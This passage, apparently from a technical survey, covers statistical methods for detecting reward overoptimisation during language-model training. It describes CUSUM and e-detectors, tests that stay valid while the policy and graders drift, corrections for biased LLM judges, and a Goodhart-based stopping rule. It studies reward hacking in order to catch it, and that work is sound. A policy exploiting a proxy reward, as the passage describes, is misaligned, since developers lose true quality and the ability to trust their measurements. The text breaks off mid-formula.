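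Huang and Veeravalli (2025), in *Finite-Horizon Quickest Change Detection Balancing Latency with False Alarm Probability*, define latency as the detection delay that a rule exceeds with only a small, chosen probability. They prove that, for any rule, latency must grow at least as fast as the logarithm of the run's length if the chance of a false alarm over the whole run stays fixed.

When the length is unknown, a constant threshold will eventually cause a false alarm if training continues for long enough. Huang and Veeravalli's version of CUSUM raises the threshold as the run goes on. At step n it is

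ζ(r) × nʳ / α,

where α is the permitted chance of any false alarm, r is a number above 1 that the developer chooses, and ζ(r) is the sum of 1/kʳ over all positive whole numbers k. The sceptic who starts at step k then has at most a chance of α / (ζ(r)kʳ) of causing a false alarm, and these chances add up to α. With r = 1.5 and α = 5%, the threshold is about 4,700 at checkpoint 20, compared with 400 for a run of known length. The theoretical delay for the sudden drop rises from 1.5 to about 2 checkpoints.

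Another approach is to give the sceptics unequal starting stakes that sum to at most 1. Later sceptics start with less and need more evidence, so the delay grows with the logarithm of the time of the change. This suits a deployed system that might run for years, but most training runs have a planned maximum length, and a constant threshold is simpler.

### E-detectors

CUSUM and Shiryaev–Roberts in their original forms need exact distributions before and after the change. Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo (2023), in *E-detectors*, removed this requirement by starting a new e-process at each step and either adding the e-processes together or taking the largest. To detect a win rate below μ₀, for example, each comparison can multiply a sceptic's wealth by

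1 + λ(μ₀ − x),

which is the earlier bet with its direction reversed. The score x can also take values between 0 and 1, such as half a point for a tie.

An e-detector is a process whose expected value at any stopping time is at most the expected value of that time, provided there has been no change. If the developer raises an alarm when the e-detector reaches 1/α, the average run length is at least 1/α, whatever the threshold. As with a single e-process, the observations need not be independent, and the healthy win rate can vary as long as it stays at or above μ₀ given the past.

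Shin and colleagues recommend adding the e-processes together. With the same threshold, the sum never raises the alarm later than the largest e-process. CUSUM could use a lower threshold, but calculating that threshold requires good knowledge of the healthy data. Shin and colleagues tested their method on the Cleveland Cavaliers' points differences over eight basketball seasons, looking for the average to rise from −1 or below to above 1. With an average run length of at least 1,000 games, the method raised the alarm during the 2014–15 season, after LeBron James had returned to the team.

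A test can work without knowing the exact distributions and still detect the change with little extra delay. *Asymptotically optimal sequential change detection for bounded means* (2026) proves this for scores between 0 and 1 whose average rises above a given level. The shortest possible delay is again log γ divided by an amount of information, now the smallest KL divergence between the new distribution and any healthy one. The paper constructs an e-detector that achieves this delay as γ grows. Subtracting every score from 1 lets it detect a fall.

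μ₀ is hard to choose for a training run. An e-detector with μ₀ = 0.62 that bets on a win rate of 0.52 would usually raise an alarm by checkpoint 2, because early checkpoints really are worse than the peak. With μ₀ = 0.50, the starting model's level, it would rarely raise one.

### When nobody knows the baseline

Some methods learn the baseline from the run itself. Shekhar and Ramdas (2023), in *Sequential change detection via backward confidence sequences*, compute one confidence sequence forwards from the first observation and another backwards from the latest. If the average has changed, the forward intervals settle near the old value and the backward intervals near the new one. The method signals a change when the two no longer overlap. When each sequence has an error rate of α, the average run length before a false alarm is at least 1/(2α) − 3/2.

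In one of their simulations, the average shifted by 0.4 standard deviations after 800 observations, equivalent to a fall of about 0.20 in win rate. In the trial they plotted, the alarm came 464 observations after the shift. The method also needs enough data from before the change. If the change comes after a single observation, nobody can distinguish it from no change.

The backward intervals generally require independent observations. Shekhar and Ramdas avoid this requirement in *Reducing sequential change detection to sequential estimation* (2023) by starting a new forward confidence sequence at each observation and raising an alarm when no single value lies in all of the current intervals. This doubles the guaranteed average run length to about 1/α without weakening the bound on detection delay.

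Saha and Ramdas's 2026 method is an e-detector for the same problem. They call it "non-partitioned" because the developer doesn't have to say in advance which distributions are healthy. For every constant win rate, it adds up the wealth of sceptics who started at different times and bet against that rate. It takes the smallest of these totals, so an alarm means no constant win rate fits the data well. If there are enough data before the change to establish the baseline, the detection delay is close to log A divided by the information per observation.

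When the distributions before and after the change are both unknown, limiting the chance of any false alarm in an endless run makes the average detection delay infinite. A run that has always been at the lower level must have a high probability of never causing an alarm. A finite period at a higher level cannot completely rule out that the run was always at the lower level, so there is always some chance of never detecting the change. Saha and Ramdas therefore prove a bound on the delay that holds with high probability, rather than a bound on its average.

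A more practical problem is that all of these methods assume quality is constant during the healthy period, whereas a healthy training run improves. With enough labels, they would raise an alarm because the policy was getting better. Shekhar and Ramdas describe a one-sided version of the backward method that reacts only to harmful changes, but it would still be slow here because its baseline is an average over the run so far, including the weak early checkpoints. In the hypothetical run, this average never rises above 0.581, and the first checkpoint after the peak to fall below that level is checkpoint 17, so even unlimited labels could not produce a correct alarm before then.

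Comparing the policy directly with a saved checkpoint avoids both problems. A policy that has not become worse should win at least half of the comparisons, so μ₀ is 0.50 and doesn't have to be estimated. Improvement also doesn't cause false alarms. But the developer still has to choose a checkpoint near the peak of true quality.

### Why a smooth peak is harder to detect than a jump

Even with the right reference, overoptimisation is difficult to detect quickly because quality hardly changes at first. For changes that develop over time, Liang and colleagues proved that when the average run length γ is long, the shortest possible detection delay is the time the total information takes to reach log γ. This total grows at a constant rate after a sudden drop, but after a smooth peak it grows very slowly at first and then very quickly.

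In the hypothetical run, the win rate has fallen by cj² at j checkpoints after the peak, with c = 0.001. A shift of δ in the average of a measurement with standard deviation σ provides about δ²/(2σ²) of information. With m labels per checkpoint, the total after J checkpoints is therefore

m c² (1⁴ + 2⁴ + … + J⁴) / (2σ²).

σ is close to 0.5 for win-or-lose comparisons with a win rate near one half. The table gives the total information for 200 and 2,000 labels per checkpoint.

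| Checkpoints after the peak | Fall in win rate | Information, 200 labels | Information, 2,000 labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.004 | 0.01 | 0.07 |
| 4 | 0.016 | 0.14 | 1.4 |
| 5 | 0.025 | 0.39 | 3.9 |
| 6 | 0.036 | 0.91 | 9.1 |
| 8 | 0.064 | 3.5 | 35 |
| 9 | 0.081 | 6.1 | 61 |

A test that starts exactly at the peak and allows a 5% chance of a false alarm needs log evidence of 3.0 (log 20). Reaching that takes about eight checkpoints with 200 labels each, or about five with 2,000 each. A sudden drop of 0.10 would provide enough evidence at the first checkpoint, even with 200 labels.

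For large J, the sum of fourth powers is close to J⁵/5. Setting the total information equal to log A and solving for J gives

J ≈ (10σ² log A / (m c²))^(1/5).

The delay therefore shrinks only as the fifth root of the number of labels per checkpoint, so halving it takes 32 times as many. If the win rate falls in a straight line, the sum contains squares instead of fourth powers, and halving the delay takes eight times as many labels. If the win rate drops suddenly, halving the delay takes twice as many.

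The fifth root also makes the threshold less important. Raising it from 20 to 400, to allow for not knowing when the peak occurs, adds only about one checkpoint to the delay in either case. Extra labels look more worthwhile if the developer cares about lost quality instead of time. By the time the evidence is sufficient, the win rate has fallen by 0.064 with 200 labels per checkpoint, which is more than half of what the policy had gained, and by 0.025 with 2,000.

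Saving labels for fewer, larger evaluations doesn't help much. With 800 labels at every fourth checkpoint, there would be enough evidence of a decline seven to ten checkpoints after the peak, depending on which checkpoints were evaluated. The simpler rule of stopping after several declines in a row is delayed by the same flat stretch.

These calculations assume that the developer knows the win rate at the peak and the shape of the decline. They also use average evidence, which single runs can differ from by a lot. After eight checkpoints with 200 labels each, the chance of having reached a threshold of 20 is only a little better than even. Real delays are therefore likely to be longer for a decline this smooth. If the developer has to estimate the peak win rate using only the labels from checkpoint 10 onwards, the average evidence doesn't reach log 20 until checkpoint 20, and it doesn't reach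 log 400 before the run ends. Direct comparisons with checkpoint 10 would avoid most of this loss if the developer had correctly guessed that it was the peak. A more abrupt decline would be easier to detect.

The CUSUM recursion also fails when the decline is gradual, because the ratio for each comparison depends on how long ago the supposed change happened, so a single running product isn't enough. Liang and colleagues give an example in which the most likely change point moves backwards after a new observation. They recalculate the evidence for every possible change point within a recent window, which is easy with only 20 checkpoints.

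### Detecting hallucinations within an answer

In *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset*, Itkin (2026) applied CUSUM to language models on a much smaller scale. The change point was the first token (a word or part of a word) of a hallucination, meaning a passage that human annotators marked as unfaithful. The detectors used 33 measurements per token, including the probabilities the model assigned to its own words. The test set contained 2,700 answers, 943 of which included a hallucination.

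At an average run length of 100 tokens, the classical bound gave a minimum delay of about 1.3 tokens, but the real detectors were much slower.

| Detector | Average delay when it caught the hallucination | Share caught |
|---|---|---|
| Linear score for each token | 30.8 tokens | 31% |
| Nonlinear score for each token | 17.9 tokens | 40% |
| Recurrent network with CUSUM | 11.5 tokens | 24% |

The recurrent network, which reads tokens in order and keeps a memory of earlier ones, was the fastest. But hallucinated passages lasted only about 11 tokens on average, so its alarm typically came around the end of the first such passage. When Itkin counted each miss as a delay lasting until the end of the answer, the average delay was 56–66 tokens.

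False alarms were also more common than one might expect from an average run length of 100 tokens. A typical answer had about 120 tokens, so by the exponential approximation, roughly 70% of answers without a hallucination would set off an alarm. Itkin notes that limiting this to 1% of answers would require a false-alarm rate per token about a hundred times lower. False alarms may also explain many of the misses. The recurrent detector caught 19% of hallucinations at an average run length of 50 tokens and 32% at 200, probably because the longer run length meant fewer alarms before the hallucination started.

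Most of the improvement over the linear detector came from a better score for each token, which reduced the delay by 12.9 tokens. Accumulating the scores with CUSUM reduced it by another 4.5 tokens. The learned score still captured less than a quarter of the estimated information in the 33 measurements. Itkin tried to improve it by generating five more answers to each prompt and checking whether they contradicted the original. This added new information but did not make the detector faster.

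## Do the guarantees hold while the policy, the prompts and the graders change?

Most change-point methods assume that quality is stable until the change, but reinforcement learning alters the policy with every update. A test is still valid if its rate of false stops stays below the stated limit, which is fairly easy to ensure. But it is useful only if it tells the developer something about the current policy, and that usually requires extra labels.

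### Why the error rate survives a changing policy

Suppose the policy changes before every comparison. Let pᵢ be the win rate of the policy in use at comparison i, averaged over the whole source of prompts. In an alarm test, the sceptic bets that the policy is bad, so each comparison multiplies wealth by

1 + λᵢ(μ₀ − xᵢ).

Given the past, the expected value of this factor is 1 + λᵢ(μ₀ − pᵢ), which is at most 1 whenever pᵢ is at least μ₀, regardless of earlier policies' win rates. The 5% limit on false stops therefore still holds if every policy in the run is healthy. In the betting game of Ramdas and colleagues, the sceptic may switch to a different experiment after each round, and a new policy counts as a different experiment.

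The guarantee holds as long as the developer fixes each bet before seeing the result, draws each prompt fresh after freezing the policy it will test, and uses a score with known limits. A score without limits could make wealth negative, so the test can use wins and losses but not raw reward-model scores. The policy may depend on earlier gold labels in any way, so the developer can train on them once the test has used them.

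In *On Continuous Monitoring of Risk Violations under Unknown Shift*, Timans, Verma and colleagues (2025) use the same kind of null hypothesis to monitor deployed models. Their null is that the expected loss, given the past, is at or below a limit at every step. They make no assumption about how the data change, but they set out the reverse test, which certifies that the risk is low, only for data whose distribution stays the same. In training, rejecting "every policy so far was healthy" shows that at least one was not, which is a good reason to investigate. But because the policy keeps changing, a rejection in the reverse test would not certify the current one, so each checkpoint still needs its own certificate.

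A valid alarm test can still be useless, because a long healthy period delays the alarm, as in Wald's test. If the sceptic bets λ = 0.4 throughout the hypothetical run, against the null that the win rate over the starting model is at least 0.50, the logarithm of their wealth falls to about −201 by the end. If the win rate then dropped to 0.40 and stayed there, their wealth would take about 10,000 more comparisons, or 51 checkpoints, to reach 20. E-detectors avoid this delay.

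### Every policy, or the average policy?

*Comparing Sequential Forecasters* (Choe and Ramdas, 2021) distinguishes a strong null hypothesis, which must hold at every step, from a weak one, which must hold only for the running average. Rejecting the strong null can mean little, since few people would expect one forecaster to beat another at every step. Rejecting the weak null shows that the running average was outside the hypothesized limit at some point.

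A betting test with a constant λ keeps its error rate under the null that the running average of the win rates never exceeds μ₀, even if some individual policies are above that limit. Under this null, the factors 1 + λ(pᵢ − μ₀) are non-negative and have an average of at most 1, so their product is also at most 1.

This is no longer true if the sceptic varies the bets. Suppose the win rate is 0.4 for 1,000 comparisons and then 0.6 for another 1,000, so that the running average never exceeds 0.5. A sceptic who bets nothing on the first 1,000 and λ = 0.4 after that will reach 20 after about 150 more comparisons, when the running average is 0.43. It is correct to reject the strong null at that point, but not the weak one. A developer who wants to adapt the bets and still make a claim about the average needs a different method, such as the confidence sequences that Choe and Ramdas derive for bounded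 scores.

### What a confidence sequence estimates when quality moves

When the win rate changes during a run, these confidence sequences estimate its running average. *Time-uniform central limit theory and asymptotic confidence sequences* (2021) extends the idea to unbounded scores, with an approximate guarantee that improves with more data.

In the hypothetical run, the current win rate falls from a peak of 0.62 at the tenth checkpoint to 0.52 at the 20th, but the average win rate since the start rises from 0.566 to 0.574. After 4,000 comparisons, a standard confidence sequence would typically run from about 0.55 to 0.60. That range correctly contains the average but excludes 0.52, the win rate of the policy the developer is about to keep.

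If quality changes, the developer also can't use the common method of narrowing the intervals by intersecting them. When the win rate is constant, all the intervals contain it with the stated probability, so the developer can keep only the values that lie in every interval so far, as the confidence sequences built earlier from betting tests do. When the average win rate moves, an early interval may correctly exclude a value that later becomes the true one. *Time-uniform, nonparametric, nonasymptotic confidence sequences* (2018) therefore recommends using only the latest interval when quality may drift.

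### Giving more weight to recent checkpoints

Using less of the old data is the obvious remedy, but it leaves fewer labels for the estimate. The table compares several ways of estimating quality at checkpoint 20, where the true win rate is 0.520. From the third row on, the margins use a normal approximation and split a 5% error rate among all the estimates of that type made during the run.

| Data used | Quantity estimated | Its value | Margin of error |
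|---|---|---|---|
| All 20 checkpoints | running average | 0.574 | ±0.02 |
| Last five, by subtracting running totals | average of the last five | 0.554 | ±0.18 |
| Last five, with separate intervals | average of the last five | 0.554 | ±0.05 |
| All, with weights halving at each step back | weighted average | 0.537 | ±0.06 |
| Checkpoint 20 only | current win rate | 0.520 | ±0.11 |

Only the last row estimates the current win rate, and its margin is larger than the entire fall from the peak. Testing each frozen checkpoint separately therefore gives the clearest claim but needs the most labels.

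The second row shows a difficulty with sliding windows. A developer can obtain the total for the last 1,000 comparisons by subtracting the total after 3,000 from the total after 4,000, but each total has a margin that grows as the run goes on. *Anytime Valid Conformal Prediction on Streaming Time Series* (2026) notes that the margin on a total must grow at least as fast as the square root of the number of observations to hold indefinitely. A window of fixed length is therefore informative only for a limited monitoring period. Separate intervals for each window avoid the problem when the length of the run is known, as in the third row.

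Some windowed guarantees assume that the changes they are meant to detect do not occur within the window. *Drift-to-Action Controllers* (2026) derives its bound for scores that are independent and have the same distribution, and a policy update within the window breaks that assumption. The bound relies on Hoeffding's inequality, which also holds for independent scores with different means, but the result then applies to the average over the window rather than to the latest policy.

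Discounting gives older results less weight without dropping them all at once. When the mean drifts, one of the methods in *Catoni-style confidence sequences for heavy-tailed mean estimation* (2022) gives an interval for an average that weights each observation in proportion to its bet. A developer could therefore make recent comparisons count more by raising the bets over time. But if the weight doubled at every checkpoint, the last bets would be about half a million times as large as the first, and most of the run would pass before the intervals became informative.

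A simpler option is to halve the logarithm of wealth before each checkpoint. Expected wealth is still at most 1 at any checkpoint chosen in advance, but it may exceed 1 at a stopping time that depends on the results, because halving shrinks past losses as well as past gains. Raising the threshold from 20 to 400 restores the 5% guarantee for a run of 20 checkpoints.

At each restart, the sceptic's wealth returns to 1 and the new test gets a share of the total error rate. Dividing 5% equally among four tests raises the threshold to 80, so detecting a win rate of 0.6 against a null of 0.5 takes about 220 comparisons instead of 150. The developer may use the results to decide when to restart, provided that the shares were fixed beforehand. For most runs, a few restarts seem better than a sliding window, especially when they coincide with the developer's deliberate changes.

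### Ignoring harmless changes

A test for any change in the data would stop nearly every training run, since the policy's answers are supposed to change. Podkopaev and Ramdas (2022), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, raise an alarm only if errors increase by more than a chosen tolerance ε. They calculate an upper confidence bound U on the model's error rate from held-out data of the original kind. As new labels arrive, they keep updating a lower bound Lₜ on the average error rate since deployment. The alarm sounds when

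Lₜ > U + ε.

A false alarm requires at least one of the two bounds to be wrong. If each has a 2.5% error rate, the probability of ever raising a false alarm is at most 5%. The guarantee requires bounded losses and independent observations, but it allows the distribution to drift.

The test was tried on a small network that recognises handwritten digits, with a tolerance of ten percentage points. It was run 50 times on clean images and 50 times on each of three types of distortion. Only shifting the digits within the image consistently caused alarms, although to a person it looks like the mildest distortion. In another experiment, a classifier gave a set of possible labels for each photograph, and the set was allowed to omit the correct label 10% of the time. With a tolerance of five points, only the thickest of three levels of artificial fog was consistently harmful. Gradual drift was also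 simulated by raising the share of one class from 0.25 to 0.85 in steps, and the test consistently detected the resulting rise in average error.

For comparison, the experiments included conformal test martingales, which bet against the hypothesis that the data are independent and identically distributed. Even with a score designed to reflect errors, these martingales behaved similarly under slow harmless drift and slow harmful drift, and sharp drifts were the only ones they detected consistently. They detected nothing when the data were bad from the start, because the distribution had not changed.

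The original method monitors a fixed model. Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2025), in *Monitoring Risks in Test-Time Adaptation*, extend it to a model that updates itself on each new batch of data, mainly so that monitoring doesn't need labels. Their test compares the average error of the whole sequence of models with the original model's error, so early improvement can hide a later decline. If the hypothetical run continued along the same curve, the current win rate would drop below 0.50 at checkpoint 21, but the running average would not do so until checkpoint 31, when the policy would win only 18% of comparisons. The test could not raise an alarm earlier than that, even with unlimited labels. The test is better suited to systems that are meant to hold their quality steady than to runs that first improve a great deal.

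### When the evaluation itself changes

**Reused prompts.** Many teams evaluate every checkpoint on the same prompts, which makes their graphs smoother, but after the first checkpoint these prompts are no longer fresh draws, and earlier results help to predict later ones. Suppose that no checkpoint is better than the starting model across all prompts, and that raters reach the same verdict on each of 200 reused prompts every time. The run ends with 4,000 comparisons, but only 200 are independent. A sceptic betting λ = 0.2 on improvement ends above 20 if the policy happens to win on at least 106 prompts, which has a probability of about 22%.

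The guarantee holds if each checkpoint is tested on new prompts. If there are too few new prompts, software can instead draw prompts at random, with replacement, from a fixed set before each comparison. The guarantee then holds for the average over that set, but not for prompts outside it. The set should be kept out of training, since the policy could otherwise improve only on those prompts.

If raters score each answer on its own and become stricter, scores fall even when the policy has not changed. The test is still valid for the scores, but the limit μ₀ no longer corresponds to the same quality. The remedy is to have the same raters compare the policy's answer with the reference model's answer to the same prompt, in the same session, without knowing which is which. Any strictness that lowers both scores equally then cancels out.

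Choe and Ramdas used paired scores in this way to compare forecasts from the website FiveThirtyEight with Las Vegas betting odds on 25,165 baseball games. Some games are harder to predict than others, but both sets of forecasts covered the same games. The betting odds were better on average over most of the period, and the analysis needed no model of how the games changed.

Pairing doesn't help if raters change what they prefer. If they start to favour longer answers, a wordy policy will win more often without having improved. A developer can watch for this by mixing in comparisons between two frozen models, such as checkpoint 10 and the starting model, whose win rate should stay constant if raters' preferences do. In the hypothetical run, 50 such comparisons per checkpoint would use a quarter of the labels, and a test comparing the win rate in the first and second halves of the run would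 still have 80% power only for shifts of about 0.08 or more.

**An updated judge model.** When a language model does the grading, updating it can change every score. The e-process still validly tests the claim that the judge in use at each step preferred the policy at least a certain share of the time. But a rejection might be due to the new judge rather than the policy, and baselines measured with the old judge no longer apply. The simplest fix is to use the same judge version for the whole run. If that is impossible, the developer should restart the test at the update, assign the new test its own share of the error rate, and have the new judge grade the reference model's answers too.

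Retraining the reward model changes what the policy is optimising and makes proxy rewards from before and after hard to compare. The usual training loss depends only on the difference between two answers' scores, so adding 5 to every score leaves the loss unchanged. A jump in proxy reward after retraining may come entirely from a shift like this. Scoring the policy and a frozen reference with the same reward model, and tracking the difference, removes the shift, though the scale may still change.

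Gold labels can be used to retrain the reward model after the test has counted them, but their prompts must not be used for evaluation again. Restarting the alarm test after retraining also makes sense, because the old evidence concerns a policy that was exploiting different mistakes in the reward model. The test's error rate would still hold without a restart.

### Tests that decide when to switch updates

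*Deciding When to Switch* (Kim, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses e-processes to train generative adversarial networks, in which a generator produces images and a discriminator learns to tell them from real ones. Developers usually alternate between training the two on a fixed schedule, such as five discriminator updates for each generator update. The paper's method instead keeps training one network until a test gives enough evidence to switch to the other.

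While the discriminator trains, the null is that real and generated images are separated by no more than a small amount. While the generator trains, the discriminator stays fixed, and the null is that it still separates them by at least b. Let D be the discriminator's score, X a real image and Y a generated one. Under this second null, the average of σ(D(Y) − D(X)) is at most 1 − b, so

σ(D(Y) − D(X)) / (1 − b)

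has an expected value of at most 1 and can serve as a bet. The images must be fresh draws, made after each update. In practice, the real ones come at random from the training set, so the guarantee is relative to that set and not to all real images.

The guarantee also covers only one phase at a time. If the null holds throughout a phase, the chance that the test ends that phase by mistake is at most α, which was 10% in the simulated experiment. The wealth resets to 1 at each switch and α stays the same, so false switches can accumulate over thousands of phases. A correct switch away from the generator can happen because the images improved or because the fixed discriminator became outdated. Either is a reason to retrain the discriminator, so the ambiguity is harmless here. It would matter more for a policy training against a fixed reward model, where better outputs would be good news but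 an outdated reward model would not.

On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, the adaptive schedule reached an average Fréchet Inception Distance (a measure of how far generated images are from real ones) of 15.9, compared with 17.5 for the best fixed schedule. With another training objective, the scores were 13.2 and 13.5, a difference smaller than the variation between runs. In the later stages of the simulated experiment, the discriminator usually reached its maximum number of updates, so the cap determined much of the schedule. These results support e-processes as a practical way to time updates, but the experiments did not test when training should end.

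### Limiting errors while a model keeps learning

*Conformal Selective Acting* (Khosravi and Huo, 2026) considers a specialist model, such as a hospital's question-answering assistant, that keeps learning after deployment. An automatic verifier checks every answer, and the operator wants at most a fraction α of the released answers to fail the check. The method withholds answers when the model's confidence is low, and it measures confidence by how often several sampled answers agree.

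The method considers 15 possible confidence cut-offs and runs an e-process for each. The null hypothesis is that the cut-off is unsafe, meaning that more than a fraction α of the answers it lets through would fail. When an e-process crosses its threshold, the method certifies that cut-off, and the system uses the most permissive cut-off certified so far. With probability at least 1 − 2δ, the share of released answers that fail stays at or below α plus a margin throughout the deployment. The margin shrinks roughly in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of answers released.

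The e-processes require only that the model and the confidence score be fixed before each round. The guarantee on released answers also requires that failures become more common as the cut-off is relaxed, and that a safe cut-off stay safe for the rest of the period. The second condition is the persistence assumption again, and overoptimisation can violate it. The bound can include an allowance for drift, but setting that allowance requires knowing how large the drift might be.

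A variant of the method restarts at scheduled times and withdraws all certificates. Recertifying the system then takes roughly 100–400 rounds. For models that update aggressively, Khosravi and Huo recommend restarting every 200–500 rounds, so recertification could take up much of the time between restarts.

One test of the method without restarts covered five combinations of model and task, with 10,300 rounds of answers generated as the models trained. In 100 repetitions, the method never exceeded the permitted failure rate, which ranged from 15% to 40%, and it released at least half of the answers. However, the repetitions shuffled the recorded rounds, which mixes early and late answers and removes much of the drift. In a separate test with 16 deliberately difficult orderings, the method again kept within the limit, but it released no answers in nine of them.

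The guarantee covers the verifier's verdicts, not the answers' true quality, and the experiments used only deterministic verifiers. When checks are expensive, Khosravi and Huo propose verifying a random fraction of the answers. The limit on errors still holds, but checking one answer in ten can make certification take up to ten times as many rounds.

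## Can a run be stopped safely without ground-truth labels?

A statistical test controls errors only about the quantity it measures. If a language model judges the comparisons, a 5% error rate means a 5% chance of stopping a run when its win rate according to the judge is not falling. Human raters may prefer different answers, and collecting more of the judge's verdicts does not fix this, because they only give a more precise estimate of the judge's preferences.

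### Allowing for a biased judge

A guarantee about true reward is still possible if the developer can bound the judge's bias. Let D be the true difference in win rate between a checkpoint and its reference, let D_J be the difference that unlimited verdicts from the judge would show, and suppose the two differ by at most b. If D is at least −ε, then D_J is at least −ε − b, so an alarm test on the judge's verdicts with a margin of ε + b keeps its guarantee on the rate of false stops. A continuation test must show that D_J exceeds −ε + b instead of −ε.

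The wider margin makes the alarm test much less sensitive. In the hypothetical run, the true win rate falls by 0.10 between checkpoints 10 and 20. If b is 0.05 and the judge overrates checkpoint 20 by 0.05, the win rate measured by the judge falls by only 0.05. That drop is within the margin even with ε = 0, so no number of verdicts would justify an alarm.

The larger problem is that the judge's bias, b, can change during training. Suppose the proxy's errors and the judge's errors are normally distributed with the same spread, have a correlation of ρ, and are unrelated to true quality. If selecting answers by proxy reward raises the proxy's average error by z, it raises the judge's average error by ρz. Reward models and judges often learn from similar data, so ρ is unlikely to be zero. A measurement of b taken before training, when z is zero, does not include this increase.

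The judge's verdicts alone cannot reveal this growing bias. If answers become longer during training and win more often, either better quality or the judge's preference for length could explain the wins. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026) shows that comparison data cannot separate the two without a further assumption. It suggests testing the assumption with a few trusted labels for each judge and task, or by showing the judge the same items presented in different ways. The second method works only for features that the evaluator can change without changing the answer's quality.

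Trusted labels can also measure how often the judge is wrong. Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Noisy but Valid*, test whether a model's failure rate is below a limit α, using a small set of human labels and a large set of verdicts. If the judge flags a share T of bad answers and a share F of good ones, a model exactly at the limit has an expected flag rate of

F + (T − F)α.

To pass, the model's flag rate must be far enough below this figure to cover the uncertainty in T, F and the flag rate itself. The table applies their formula to a limit of 25%, with 100 human labels and 10,000 verdicts. It shows how low the true failure rate must be for the model to have a 50% chance of passing at a 5% error rate.

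| Evidence | Failure rate needed |
|---|---|
| Human labels only | 18% |
| Judge that flags 80% of bad and 10% of good answers | 17% |
| Judge that flags 95% of bad and 5% of good answers | 21% |
| The better judge, with its error rates known exactly | 24% |

Adding 10,000 verdicts from the weaker judge gives a slightly worse estimate than using the 100 human labels alone, because 100 labels are too few to measure the judge's errors well. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) similarly finds that a corrected judge beats human labels alone only under some conditions. The advantage is largest when the judge is accurate and the true rate is near one half, as win rates often are. The answers labeled by humans and those scored by the judge must also come from the same model. The judge may make new kinds of errors on a new policy's answers, so the developer needs fresh human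 labels at each checkpoint.

### A stopping rule based on geometry

*Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) proposes a stopping rule that uses no gold labels during the run but assumes a limit on how much the proxy can differ from the true reward.

The analysis covers an agent that moves between a finite number of states by choosing actions. A reward function assigns a number to every pair of state and action, so it can be written as a vector R. Each policy has a vector η of how often it takes each action in each state, with later steps counting for less. The policy's expected total reward is the dot product η · R, the sum of each frequency times its reward. The possible values of η form a convex shape with flat faces.

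Some parts of a reward vector don't affect which policy is better, because they contribute the same amount to every policy's return. Karwowski and colleagues remove these parts by projecting each vector onto the directions in which η can move. Let r be the projected proxy and θ the angle between it and the projected true reward. If θ is 0°, the two rewards rank all policies identically, and if it is 90°, moving η in the direction of r leaves true reward unchanged.

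This picture explains why true reward can rise and then fall. At first, η is inside the shape and training can move it straight along r, which raises true reward if θ is below 90°. Eventually η reaches a face, where the policy no longer uses some action. Training must then follow the face, and each later face can turn it further from r. The proxy reward still rises, but more slowly, and the new direction may lower true reward.

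Let J be the expected proxy reward. The rule stops at the first checkpoint i for which

[J(πᵢ₊₁) − J(πᵢ)] / ‖ηᵢ₊₁ − ηᵢ‖ < sin θ × ‖r‖,

and keeps πᵢ. The left side is the proxy reward gained per unit of movement. A step straight along r would gain ‖r‖ per unit, so if θ is at most 30°, training stops when the gain drops below half of that.

The stopping condition can be proved using only angles. If a step makes an angle φ with r, its gain per unit of movement is ‖r‖ cos φ. Every candidate for the true reward lies within θ of r, so its angle with the step is at most φ + θ. If φ + θ is at most 90°, the step cannot lower the reward under any candidate. If it is larger, tilting r away from the step by θ gives a candidate under which the step does lower the reward. The boundary is at φ = 90° − θ, where cos φ = sin θ, which is the stopping condition.

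Karwowski and colleagues also state that the rule is optimal in the worst case. If the gain per unit of movement keeps shrinking, as it does when training always takes the steepest path, the checkpoint it keeps has the highest guaranteed true reward in the run. The angle argument alone supports a slightly weaker claim. No step before the stop lowers the true reward for any candidate, and the next step would lower it for at least one, but not necessarily for the candidate with the lowest true reward.

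### What the rule gives up

Karwowski and colleagues tested the rule in small simulated environments, including grids of up to 14 × 14 squares and random environments with up to 512 states. Without early stopping, true reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of their experiments. With the rule and the correct θ, it never fell. The table shows how much true reward was lost by stopping early under one of their two training methods, and the other gave similar results.

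| Environment | Average loss | Median loss |
|---|---|---|
| Grid with a cliff | 44% | 44% |
| Grid with a safe path | 41% | 36% |
| Plain grid | 29% | 21% |
| Tree | 20% | 10% |
| Random | 10% | 0.1% |

The losses were smaller when θ was small. Even among the runs with overoptimisation, the rule did not always help. A line fitted to those runs suggests that stopping early helped only when overoptimisation would have reduced true reward by more than about a fifth of its possible range, though individual runs varied widely around the line.

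A commenter on *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, a blog post that introduces the paper, guessed that the rule would stop training too early to be useful. Suppose the proxy rewards the video-game character Mario for moving right. A little training also makes Mario more likely to fall into a pit, so a reward for falling into pits looks compatible with the proxy at first. To protect that reward, training would have to stop before Mario learned to jump the first pit. Another commenter replied that a limit on θ can exclude such a perverse reward. This is a good answer when θ is small, but the experiments show that the loss from stopping early can still be large. Karwowski and colleagues call the rule pessimistic and recommend it where avoiding overoptimisation matters much more than performance.

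θ is hard to choose. Another commenter objected that a proxy usually fails because it stops resembling the true goal in new situations, rather than because it is slightly wrong everywhere. For example, a reward for dead snakes works until people start farming snakes. A co-author of the paper replied that θ weights all states and actions equally, so a proxy that is right only about familiar behaviour already has a large θ. A developer who estimates θ from the current policy's answers will therefore probably underestimate it. If the estimate is too low, the guarantee fails and the result can be as bad as with no rule. An overestimate is safe but makes the rule stop earlier.

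The rule is also impractical for a language model. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁹⁴ possible answers of 20 tokens, too many to write down η, and estimates of ‖ηᵢ₊₁ − ηᵢ‖ from samples would be poor. KL divergence can't be substituted because the proof relies on Euclidean distance. Karwowski and colleagues suggest alternating between training and collecting more information about the reward. A small gain in proxy reward per unit of movement could then be a signal to buy gold labels, which seems better than using it to end the run.

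### Making a few gold labels go further

A developer who can afford some gold labels can combine them with cheap scores without trusting the scores. Suppose a judge scores the checkpoint's answers to a large number N of prompts, and raters label the answers to n other prompts drawn from the same source. Let c be the judge's score and y the gold label. The corrected estimate is

(average of c over the N prompts) + (average of y − c over the n labelled prompts).

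Its expected value is E(c) + E(y) − E(c) = E(y), however biased the judge is. Its variance is

Var(c)/N + Var(y − c)/n,

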